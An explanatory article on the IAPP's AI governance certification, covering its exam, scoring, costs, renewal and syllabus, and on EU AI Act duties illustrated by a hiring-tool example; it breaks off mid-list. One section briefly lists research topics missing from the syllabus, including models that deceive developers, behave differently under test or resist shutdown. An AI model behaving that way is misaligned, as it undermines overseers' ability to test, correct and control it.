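# The IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification

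## What is the AIGP, and how does a person earn it?

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) is a certification for people who oversee how organisations develop, buy and use AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a non-profit membership association based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, has offered the exam since April 2024. A candidate earns the certification by passing this one exam, which has 100 multiple-choice questions, and keeps it by paying a fee and reporting 20 credits of continuing education every two years. The certification covers AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and controls an organisation uses to direct and check its development and use of AI.

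### From privacy to AI governance

The IAPP began in 2000 as the Privacy Officers Association. It merged with a competing group in 2002 and took its present name in 2003. Membership reached 10,000 in 2012 and passed 50,000 in 2019, as new privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, raised demand for people who understood them. By then the IAPP ran three certification programmes, which it still offers. The Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP) covers privacy law and now has separate exams for Asia, Canada, China, Europe and the United States. The Certified Information Privacy Manager (CIPM) covers running a privacy programme, and the Certified Information Privacy Technologist (CIPT) covers building data protection into products. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), the AIGP has no regional versions, so lawyers and engineers in different countries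 all sit the same exam.

The IAPP moved into AI on 10 May 2023, when it announced an AI Governance Center that would run a newsletter, a yearly conference, and a new training course and certification (IAPP, 2023). Tech Brew (2023) reported that privacy executives from Microsoft, IBM and Google joined as advisers. At the launch, the IAPP cited a 2023 survey it had conducted with the consultancy FTI. More than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The survey doesn't show whether privacy staff were the best people for the work, but J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, argued that they had experience that would transfer, such as applying rules from many jurisdictions to a technology whose risks were still unclear. The IAPP also had a ready audience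 for a new course. InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?* reported that it represented 80,000 professionals.

In June 2023 the IAPP released the AIGP's body of knowledge, which lists what the exam may test, as eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* (2023) reported that week. Training followed later that year. The IAPP's other programmes typically took a year to build, but it built this course in 17 weeks, partly by inviting specialists to its headquarters to record video lessons. It held back a printed textbook because the field was changing too quickly.

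The IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024. It went on sale on 2 April, and the first sitting was two days later at the association's Global Privacy Summit. The Center has since begun to define the field's jobs as well. In September 2026, *AI Governance Skills Framework*, by the Center's managing director, Ashley Casovan, introduced a set of standard roles and skills.

### Sitting the exam

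The AIGP has no prerequisites, so candidates do not need a particular degree, job or course. However, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists the IAPP's training in a government catalogue, says experience in AI, privacy or data governance helps.

The candidate buys the exam from the IAPP's online store and then has one year to book and sit it. Pearson VUE, a commercial testing company, runs the exam at more than 6,000 test centres or on the candidate's own computer under remote supervision. The IAPP also sometimes offers the exam on paper at its conferences, most recently in Seattle in October 2026.

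The exam rules differ somewhat between the two main options, a test centre and home. At a test centre, the candidate shows two forms of identification and leaves all devices and reading matter outside. The candidate may leave the room at any time, but the clock keeps running. The IAPP's (2025) candidate handbook, which took effect in September 2025, requires a candidate testing at home to photograph the room from four angles. Software compares the candidate's face with an identity document, although a person will do this instead on request. A proctor then watches and listens through the webcam and microphone but cannot see the questions. Reading a question aloud, covering part of the face or leaving the desk outside the scheduled break can end the attempt and forfeit the fee.

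Candidates have 2.75 hours to answer 100 questions, an average of 99 seconds each. There is a 15-minute break halfway through, which is why the IAPP sometimes calls this a three-hour exam. Candidates must submit their first 50 answers before the break and cannot go back to them.

According to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page, 85 of the exam's 100 questions count towards the result. The other 15 are unscored; testing bodies commonly use such questions to try out new material. The AIGP handbook issued at launch (IAPP, 2024) said that about 30% of the questions were tied to case studies, which ask candidates to read a scenario and apply what they have studied to it.

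Under that launch handbook, each question also had one correct answer. Under the September 2025 handbook, a question may have several, and the exam clearly marks those questions. The IAPP's *Certification FAQs* give the form as "Select 3 of the 5 options below", with no partial credit. Choosing three of five options allows ten possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in ten, compared with one in four on an ordinary four-option question. Guessing is still worthwhile, because a wrong answer lowers the score no more than a blank does.

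### What a score of 300 means

The IAPP reports results on a scale from 100 to 500, and a candidate needs 300 to pass. A score of 300 does not mean the candidate answered 60% of the questions correctly.

After a trial period and statistical analysis, a board of experts reviews the whole exam and each question, then decides how many scored questions a candidate must answer correctly to pass. The IAPP converts this number, called the cut score, to 300 and a perfect paper to 500, and scales the other scores accordingly. Every scored question is worth the same, and no part of the exam has its own minimum score.

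In its handbook the IAPP illustrates this with an invented exam of 75 scored questions and a cut score of 50. Fifty correct answers give 300 and 75 give 500, so each question above the cut adds 200 ÷ 25 = 8 points. The same step applies below it:

score = 300 + 8 × (correct answers − 50)

The lowest possible score is 100, for 25 or fewer correct answers. Passing requires answering two-thirds of the questions correctly, so someone who answers 45 correctly, or 60%, scores 260 and fails.

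The AIGP has 85 scored questions. A cut score of 51 (60%) or 64 (about 75%) would appear on a candidate's report as 300 in either case. Candidates cannot convert their score into a percentage because the IAPP does not tell them how many questions they answered correctly. They receive an overall score and a percentage for each domain, or broad area of the body of knowledge. Averaging the domain percentages does not give the overall percentage, because the domains contain different numbers of questions.

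The conversion accounts for slight differences in difficulty between the several versions of the exam that the IAPP uses. On the common scale, 300 represents the same standard for every version.

Candidates learn their result as soon as they finish the exam. Those who fail can buy another attempt but must wait at least seven days before taking it. Those who pass must be IAPP members or have paid a certification maintenance fee before their certificate becomes active. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Exam* store page, the nonmember exam price includes the fee for the first two years. Nonmembers therefore owe USD 250 only at renewal, although other IAPP documents can give the impression that it is due upon passing.

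### Training and textbook

The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study and says that no paid material is necessary. The body of knowledge and the handbook are free, and nothing outside the body of knowledge can appear on the exam. The IAPP's paid self-paced course, *AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Online Training*, has eight video modules and covers the equivalent of 13 hours of live teaching. Other paid options include live online classes, classroom courses and group training for employers. The IAPP keeps the people who write and teach its courses away from the exam questions, so instructors know only the topics the exam covers.

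The AIGP had no textbook in 2023, but in 2026 the IAPP published *AI Governance*, a 388-page book with Kevin Fumai as lead author. It covers regulation, risk assessment, and model development and deployment, with material on cybersecurity and AI agents.

Outside companies also teach the course as official training partners. The IAPP vets them on their expertise, reputation, marketing plans and credit history. Their instructors must hold the certification they teach and use the IAPP's materials. The IAPP's partner directory marks those that teach the AIGP with a seal. Partners with the seal include Privacy Ref in the United States, QA in the United Kingdom, Pembroke Privacy in Ireland, TSTC in the Netherlands, Infosec Train in India, Straits Interactive in Singapore and Antebellum in Brazil. Some other partners, such as BSI and Firebrand Training, are listed for privacy courses only. The price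 of Privacy Ref's two-day classes includes an exam voucher and, for first-time students, a year of IAPP membership. The IAPP's *Why you should take Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional training* warns against unauthorised trainers who guarantee a pass.

### What it costs

The exam costs USD 649 for members and USD 799 for nonmembers, the same as at launch. The self-paced course costs USD 995 for members and USD 1,195 for nonmembers, and the printed textbook costs USD 85 for members and USD 95 for nonmembers. Standard membership costs USD 295 a year. A newcomer who joins for the lower prices and relies on membership to keep the certificate active must stay a member throughout the first two-year term, which adds USD 590 in dues.

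| Purchase (USD, before tax and delivery) | Existing member | New member, with two years' dues | Nonmember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 649 | 1,239 | 799 |
| Exam and textbook | 734 | 1,324 | 894 |
| Exam and self-paced training | 1,644 | 2,234 | 1,994 |
| Exam, training and textbook | 1,729 | 2,319 | 2,089 |

Joining only for the discount therefore does not pay. The largest saving in the table is USD 360, which covers one year's dues but not two. Membership may still be worthwhile for someone who wants its other benefits. The IAPP's *AIGP Practice Exam Digital*, a set of 100 practice questions, costs another USD 50 for members and USD 60 for nonmembers.

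The launch handbook set a reduced exam price of USD 475 for members and USD 625 for nonmembers, available to people retaking the exam and to anyone who already holds another IAPP certification. This makes the AIGP fairly cheap to add for privacy professionals who already hold one. Santa Clara Law students can pay even less, with USD 323 covering the online training, a digital textbook, an exam voucher and a year's student membership.

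### Keeping the certification

The certification lasts two years. To renew it, a holder needs 20 continuing education credits over that term and either current membership or the USD 250 fee. The credit requirement is set out in the continuing education policy (IAPP, 2025), to which the September 2025 handbook directs holders. In its 2026 study guide, the IAPP loosely refers to "annual" requirements of 20 credits.

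A credit corresponds roughly to an hour of activity related to the body of knowledge. The main ways of earning credits are as follows.

| Activity | Credits | Most per term |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP conference or web conference | 1 per hour | No limit |
| IAPP training course | 13 per course | 13 |
| Another organisation's event or web conference | 1 per hour | No limit |
| Another organisation's training course | 1 per hour | 12 |
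| Academic class | 3 per academic class hour | 12 |
| Speaking at another organisation's event | 3 per hour, then 1 per hour for repeats | 12 |
| Writing an article | 2 per article | No limit |
| Mentoring | 3 per mentorship | No limit |
| Reading | 1 per 40 pages or 10,000 words | 5 |

The requirement is not hard to meet. Twenty hours of relevant webinars, with no test, would be enough. So would attending the main conference and a training class at the IAPP's 2026 Global Summit, which earned 12 and 13 credits respectively, provided the person was already certified. Holders of several IAPP certifications can count the same activity towards each one it is relevant to. Holders can also retake the exam instead of earning credits.

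The launch handbook allowed up to seven credits for practical work such as auditing an AI system, drafting AI policies or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The 2025 policy does not list this kind of work.

The IAPP records credits from most of its own events automatically, and holders report the rest themselves. They only have to send proof if they are selected for one of the IAPP's random monthly audits, but anyone who claims credit for an activity they did not take part in immediately and permanently loses the certification. Up to ten surplus credits earned in the last six months of a term carry over to the next. If a holder falls short, the certification is suspended, and the holder must earn the missing credits in the next term in addition to the 20 that term requires. If the certification is still suspended when that term ends, the IAPP revokes it, and the holder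 must pass the exam again to regain it.

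## What does the body of knowledge cover?

The current version of the AIGP body of knowledge, 2.1, took effect on 2 February 2026. It has four domains: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of AI deployment and use. A little over half of the scored questions typically come from the two domains on development and deployment.

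### How the document is built

Each domain contains three or four competencies, which are broad areas of knowledge. Each competency has a list of performance indicators, which describe tasks or abilities that a question can test. Competency I.B, for example, covers setting an organisation's expectations for AI governance, and one of its indicators is defining the roles and responsibilities of the people involved. The previous version of the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint*, version 2.0.1 (2025), had 13 competencies and 60 indicators. Version 2.1 also has 13 competencies.

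The document also contains the exam blueprint, which gives the minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain and competency. The domain ranges did not change between versions 2.0.1 and 2.1.

| Domain | Questions | Midpoint | Share of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | 18 | 21% |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | 21 | 25% |
| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |
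| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |
| Total | 77–93 | 85 | 100% |

The midpoints add up to 85, the number of scored questions, so the ranges appear to exclude the 15 unscored ones. A candidate may see more questions on a domain than its stated maximum. The minimums add up to 77 and the maximums to 93, so the domains cannot all be at their minimum or maximum in the same exam. If one domain has more scored questions than its midpoint, another must have fewer.

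Individual topics get few questions. In version 2.1, AI-specific laws account for 6–8 questions, or 7–9% of the scored total. All the material from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together accounts for another 3–5 questions, or 4–6%.

The blueprint does not set a number of questions for each indicator. With 85 questions and 60 indicators, the average is about 1.4 questions per indicator, but an exam could have several questions on one indicator and none on another.

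### Who writes and approves it

A volunteer group, the AIGP Exam Development Board, reviews and updates the body of knowledge. According to the IAPP's *Exam Development Boards roles and expectations*, members also write and approve exam questions, study statistics on how candidates answered them, and approve the minimum passing score. They comment on the questions in job task analysis surveys, which certification bodies use to find out what practitioners do at work. Members serve three-year terms, must hold the certification they oversee, and cannot belong to the IAPP's training faculty.

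The IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board* page listed 25 members in early 2026. Fifteen of them held the AIGP and at least one of the IAPP's privacy certifications. Many were lawyers or privacy executives at employers including Mastercard, Lockheed Martin, Sony Pictures and the law firm Mayer Brown. Members from other backgrounds included a specialist in statistical modelling and AI ethics at Nationwide Insurance and the chief of responsible technology at Northrop Grumman.

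A second group, the Certification Advisory Board, oversees all the IAPP's certifications. The IAPP's *Certification Advisory Board roles and expectations* gives it the job of approving each certification's scope, exams and scaled cut points, and of protecting certifications from conflicting interests such as training and marketing. Its members must hold one of the IAPP's three privacy certifications, so someone with only the AIGP is not eligible. Nobody can serve on this board and an exam development board at the same time.

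The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2024) says that the association developed the first body of knowledge with the advisory board of its AI Governance Center. A 2024 copy of the IAPP's *AI Governance Center* page names 21 board members, including privacy executives from Microsoft, Google and IBM, a lawyer from OpenAI, officials from NIST and Singapore's media regulator, and academics from Oxford and Brown. IBM staff also commented on drafts, the IAPP reported when it released the body of knowledge in 2023. One of those staff members, Heather Domin, later joined the exam development board.

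Brenda Leong, who was executive editor of the AIGP training curriculum, also sat on the Center's advisory board, which helped draw up the public list of topics. The IAPP developed the exam itself separately.

### The four domains

The examples below come from the indicators in version 2.0.1, most of which 2.1 carried over with small changes of wording.

The foundations domain covers practices that apply to organisations of any size, in any industry. Candidates must identify the characteristics of AI that call for comprehensive governance, such as its opacity, dependence on data and probabilistic outputs. They must also know how governance should differ with a company's size, maturity, industry and tolerance for risk. For instance, a small firm that buys one chatbot has different needs from a bank that builds its own lending models.

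The largest competency in this domain, with 6–8 questions in version 2.0.1, covers policies for the whole life of an AI system, from assessing a proposed use through data collection, training and deployment to handling incidents. Candidates also need to know how to update an organisation's existing privacy and security policies for AI and how to manage risks from suppliers.

Domain II covers both general laws and laws written for AI. One indicator deals with how privacy rules on notice, consent and purpose limitation apply to AI. Purpose limitation means that an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it collected them for, which matters when a company wants to train a model on old customer records. Other indicators cover intellectual property, consumer protection, product liability and discrimination in areas such as employment, credit, housing and insurance.

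General laws get more questions than AI-specific laws. If we take the midpoints again, Domain II has 21 questions. Seven cover AI-specific laws and four cover standards, which leaves ten for privacy and the other general laws.

Domain III follows an AI system from design to release and maintenance. At the design stage, candidates must be able to perform or review an impact assessment, a documented study of the benefits and harms the system may bring. They must also be able to identify and manage risks, for example with a matrix that rates each possible harm by probability and severity. The domain also covers checking that the organisation has the right to use the data, and documenting where the data came from and how they were handled. Candidates must also be able to plan and perform tests for performance, security, bias and interpretability (how well people can understand the way a model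 reaches its outputs).

Release and maintenance is the largest part of Domain III, with 8–10 questions in version 2.0.1. Before release, the governance professional may need to prepare a model card, a summary of what the model does, how it performed in tests and its limits. After release, the work includes monitoring, scheduling updates and retraining, and working with colleagues to find out why incidents happened. Possible causes include poor data, insufficient testing and drift, a change over time in a model's performance or the data it receives. One sample question in the IAPP study guide is about which metrics to track once a model is in use. Data drift, data quality and latency (how long the model takes to respond) are sensible choices, while historical training data and internal training processes belong to an earlier stage.

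Domain IV covers choosing and deploying an AI system, whether the organisation built it or obtained it elsewhere. Candidates need to understand the differences between types of model, such as proprietary and open-source, and between ways of running them, such as in the cloud or on premises. They must also be able to evaluate the terms of a vendor's contract or an open-source licence. Once the system is running, they have to forecast and reduce the risks of unintended uses and plan how to communicate with people outside the organisation. The competency for this last stage, deployment and use, had the highest question range in version 2.0.1, at 9–11 questions.

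Domains III and IV overlap a good deal. Both include impact assessments, identifying the laws that apply, continuous monitoring, and periodic audits and security tests, often in identical words. The IAPP uses "developer" and "deployer" to distinguish sets of tasks rather than types of organisation, because the same organisation may do both. A question on auditing could therefore come from either domain, depending on whether its scenario concerns building a system or using one.

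### How it has changed since 2023

The IAPP released the first body of knowledge in June 2023 and described it as having "six main parts". Cornelia Kutterer, a member of the Center's advisory board, said that it covered the fundamentals of machine learning, evolving safety research and the EU AI Act, then still a proposal. There was no exam blueprint yet. Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, expected a review every six months.

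By April 2024, when the exam went on sale, the IAPP handbook referred to seven domains. The difference may reflect an added domain or a different way of counting.

The largest revision came with version 2, which applied to the exam from 3 February 2025. The IAPP cut the seven domains to four, partly by merging overlapping indicators, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. It removed the history of AI, laws and frameworks not yet approved or adopted, and material it considered too technical and not tied to governance. It also removed all of Domain VII, "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns". The IAPP said it wanted to focus on practical responsibilities instead of theoretical questions.

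The IAPP also listed six new indicators in 2025:

- the characteristics of AI that require a comprehensive approach to governance
- the differences between developers, deployers and users
- NIST's ARIA programme, which deals with methods and measurements for AI safety
- the differences between types of AI model
- impact assessments of a model that an organisation has selected
- the issues a company faces when it deploys its own proprietary model.

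The exam changed less than the outline did. The IAPP typically updates about 10–15% of each exam version every year, and it told candidates that the 2025 versions were updates of the existing exam.

In version 2.0.1, the EU AI Act was the only AI-specific law with its own competency, worth 5–7 questions. The IAPP left out individual US state laws on AI because they were "piecemeal" and could crowd out other subjects. It expected people working under one of those laws to study it on their own.

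Version 2.1 widened this competency from the EU AI Act to AI-specific laws in general. The IAPP said it now covers other AI legislation that has passed. Its range rose to 6–8 questions, while the range for standards and tools fell from 4–6 to 3–5, so Domain II as a whole stayed the same size.

Version 2.1 also added ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impacts of AI systems, and a reference to agentic systems, which can carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. In many places it added "system" where the earlier text had only "model". A model is the trained component that produces an output, whereas a system also includes the software, data sources and controls around it. A company could build an unsafe system around a well-tested model, for example by giving it access to confidential files.

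The body of knowledge is now reviewed every year. Neither the IAPP's exam page nor its 2026 study guide mentions a version for 2027. The IAPP promises candidates at least 90 days' notice before new content appears in the exam, so a change announced on 5 December 2026 could not take effect before 5 March 2027.

### AI safety subjects in the text

Several subjects from AI safety research appear in the body of knowledge, mostly as examples within broader indicators. The table shows where they appeared in version 2.0.1.

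| Subject | Competency | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | I.A, why AI needs governance | An example of a risk, listed as "misalignment with objectives" |
| Autonomy | I.A, why AI needs governance | A characteristic of AI that calls for governance |
| General-purpose models | II.C, the EU AI Act | The distinct legal requirements for these models |
| Human oversight | II.C, the EU AI Act; III.A, design | A legal requirement and a design consideration |
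| Interpretability | III.B, data, training and testing | One of several kinds of test |
| Red teaming | III.C, release and maintenance; IV.C, deployment and use | A periodic check on performance, reliability and safety |
| Shutting a system down | IV.C, deployment and use | A policy and controls to "deactivate or localize" a model |

Some of these entries use terms more broadly or narrowly than safety researchers do. Researchers generally use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The indicator does not define the word, and "misalignment with objectives" could equally describe a product that fails to meet a business need. The shutdown indicator gives regulatory requirements and performance problems as reasons for deactivating a model, but does not mention a system that resists being turned off.

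Other subjects from the study of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are absent from both the 2.0.1 text and the IAPP's summary of changes for 2.1:

- loss of human control over AI systems
- models that deceive their developers or behave differently when they detect a test
- tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon
- the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves
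- the safety frameworks in which AI companies set conditions for developing or releasing stronger models
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

Exam questions could still touch on some of these topics, because many indicators list only examples, introduced with "e.g." Security testing could include protecting model weights, for example, and the potential for misuse could include biological weapons. Questions on general-purpose models could also cover the EU AI Act's extra rules for the riskiest of them.

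The IAPP covers frontier AI in its news and commentary. *A view from DC*, an opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan from 4 December 2026, described a shift in US policy proposals. Earlier proposals, including the bill that became California's SB 53 in 2025, treated a model as a finished object that a regulator could review at certain points. The newest ones would regulate the speed of AI development. If the IAPP keeps to its 2025 decision to leave out emerging laws, such proposals will not enter the body of knowledge unless they become law.

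## What do the laws and frameworks on the syllabus require?

Of the four main instruments on the syllabus, only the EU AI Act is binding law. The others are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the OECD AI Principles and the standard ISO/IEC 42001.

| Instrument | What kind of document it is | Whom it addresses | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Fines, or removal of the product from the market |
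| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation | No direct penalty |
| OECD AI Principles | Principles that governments have endorsed | Governments, and organisations that build or run AI | Political criticism at most |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard with optional certification | Any organisation | No certificate, and perhaps a lost contract |

To see how the laws and frameworks differ, suppose a retailer with shops across Europe buys software that reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the highest scorers first. The vendor trained the software on records of past hiring. Recruiters can overrule the ranking.

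### Why the EU treats the tool as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act's four risk tiers for AI systems. The top tier covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but subject to detailed duties. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. Most other systems carry no new duties beyond a general one on staff training.

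Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *Recital 57* explains that this is because hiring systems may repeat historical discrimination, for example against women, people with disabilities or certain age groups. The retailer's tool learned from past hiring decisions, so it could pick up earlier recruiters' preferences.

A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. In the European Commission's recruitment examples, software that schedules interviews or checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register is exempt. A tool that scores and ranks applicants is high-risk even when recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a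 primary input to their decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that adding a "human in the loop" does not by itself change the classification.

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Minor details could still change, but applicant ranking is unlikely to be dropped because Annex III itself lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

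### What the vendor and the retailer must do

Under the Act, the vendor is the provider, the party that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its work.

The provider has more obligations. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and a means of human oversight, and test accuracy, robustness and security. Article 16 of the Act also requires a quality management system, a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale, a signed declaration, the CE mark and registration. The vendor of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission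 estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

The retailer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which reproduces the text of the law. Applied to the ranking tool, they are:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- put people with the right competence, training and authority in charge of overseeing it
- make sure that any data the retailer controls, such as the job descriptions it feeds in, are relevant and representative
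- monitor the tool, and if it may present a risk, stop using it and tell the vendor and the regulator
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace
- tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system.

A rejected applicant may also ask the retailer for an explanation. According to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* page, this right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the retailer must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. That could be hard if the retailer never asked the vendor how the scores work.

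A public body such as a city council must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but an ordinary private employer such as a retailer can use the same tool without this assessment.

The retailer can also become a provider. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that a deployer that modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. The retailer could do this by putting its own name on the tool or by substantially modifying it, for example by retraining it on the retailer's records in a way the vendor had not planned for.

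### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed the duties because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

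The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original dates come from the 2024 text of the Act.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first eight bans | Literacy duty softened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Date unchanged |
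| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force | Extra time for some existing systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | New ban; marking date moved from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state | Moved from August 2026 |
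| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring | Moved from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved from August 2027 |

For the retailer, this leaves three sets of rules in force today. The bans prohibit the tool from reading emotions from an applicant's face in a video interview, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace for this purpose. If the tool includes a chatbot that talks to applicants, the vendor must design it so that they know it is a machine. The retailer must also "take measures to support" its recruiters' AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The original Article 4 required it to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as it could.

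The European Union's amending regulation also made it easier to test for bias. An employer may want to know whether the tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, but ethnicity is among the kinds of data that EU privacy law protects most strictly. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data, as an exception, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them afterwards. The article does not require deployers to test for bias.

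The rule in Article 111 on systems already on the market matters more than the postponement. If the vendor sells the first copy of the ranking tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to any copy of that type and model, including those sold later, until its design changes significantly. A private employer could in theory use an unchanged tool for many years without having to meet the duties in Article 26. But most vendors update their software often, so much will depend on which updates regulators count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

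### General-purpose models and fines

The vendor may have built its tool on a large language model from another company. The Act has separate rules for these general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The model's maker must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

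These rules have applied since August 2025. Model makers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. The law firm Arendt's *AI Act* timeline records that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate the same month. The vendor is still responsible for the hiring system, even though the model maker is responsible for the model.

The Act sets maximum fines in three steps, each a sum of money or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

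- €35 million or 7% for a banned practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those of providers and deployers
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information.

Makers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies instead, and the 2026 changes extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" for the second and third steps. For example, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million for breaching its duties as a deployer, while a company with the same turnover but too many employees to qualify could pay €15 million.

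### Other laws that already cover the tool

Privacy and discrimination law already apply to an employer's ranking tool, so waiting until December 2027 to examine it would be a legal risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the employer to have a legal basis for processing applications and to tell applicants what it does with them. It will often also require a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Applicants could make the same argument about a ranking if recruiters simply interview whoever is at the top.

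Discrimination law applies to the result of a hiring decision, whatever method the employer used. A tool that marks down gaps in employment would put many women at a disadvantage, even though it may look neutral, and the employer would have to justify it. If the retailer also hires in New York City, it needs an independent bias audit no more than a year before using a tool of this kind.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats recruitment as a "high-impact" use. Duties for such uses include risk management, human oversight and telling people that AI is being used. The maximum fine is 30 million won, far below European maximums, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

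### Managing the tool with the NIST framework

The AI Act sets out what a deployer must do but gives little guidance on how to organise the work. The NIST framework, released in January 2023, is more useful for that. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as intended for voluntary use. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes, and an organisation can choose the categories and outcomes that suit it.

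Govern covers the policies and responsibilities that the other three functions depend on. The retailer would decide how much risk it accepts in hiring, set terms for suppliers, and name someone who can refuse or withdraw the tool. It would also list the tool in an inventory, so that a local manager could not quietly start using it for promotions.

Map means working out the context before relying on the system, including what the tool is for, who it could harm, and what it replaces. A shop that receives 40 applications for a job may not need the tool at all. Mapping would also show that the training data came from past hires, and that applicants, who bear most of the risk, have no say in the purchase.

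Measure is the testing stage. One simple test compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it puts 50 of 100 men on the shortlist and 35 of 100 women. The ratio of the two rates is:

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. It is not proof, since the two groups may differ in relevant experience and small samples vary by chance. A ratio above 0.80 does not prove that the tool is acceptable either. The retailer would also need to know whether high scorers do the job well, because a tool can treat every group alike and still fail to predict job performance.

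The Manage function means acting on the results. The retailer could reject the tool, ask the vendor to correct it, or limit it to sorting applications that a person will read anyway. Recruiters could also read a random sample of low-ranked applications. This takes little time, and it matters because the power to override the ranking does little for a good applicant in 200th place if nobody reads the application. Manage also includes a plan for switching the tool off and hiring without it.

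Since 2023, NIST has supplemented the framework with a profile for generative AI (July 2024), which would be relevant if the tool contains a language model, and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026). It is also revising the framework. According to the page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In version 1.0, one of the six govern categories deals with diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. Bias testing is a separate item under measure, and an edit to voluntary guidance would not change the discrimination laws that make such testing prudent.

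Voluntary guidance can still have some legal effect. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

### What the OECD principles call for

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, as a recommendation to governments. They are not legally binding, although the governments that endorse them make a political commitment to follow them. There are five principles for organisations that build or run AI:

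- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
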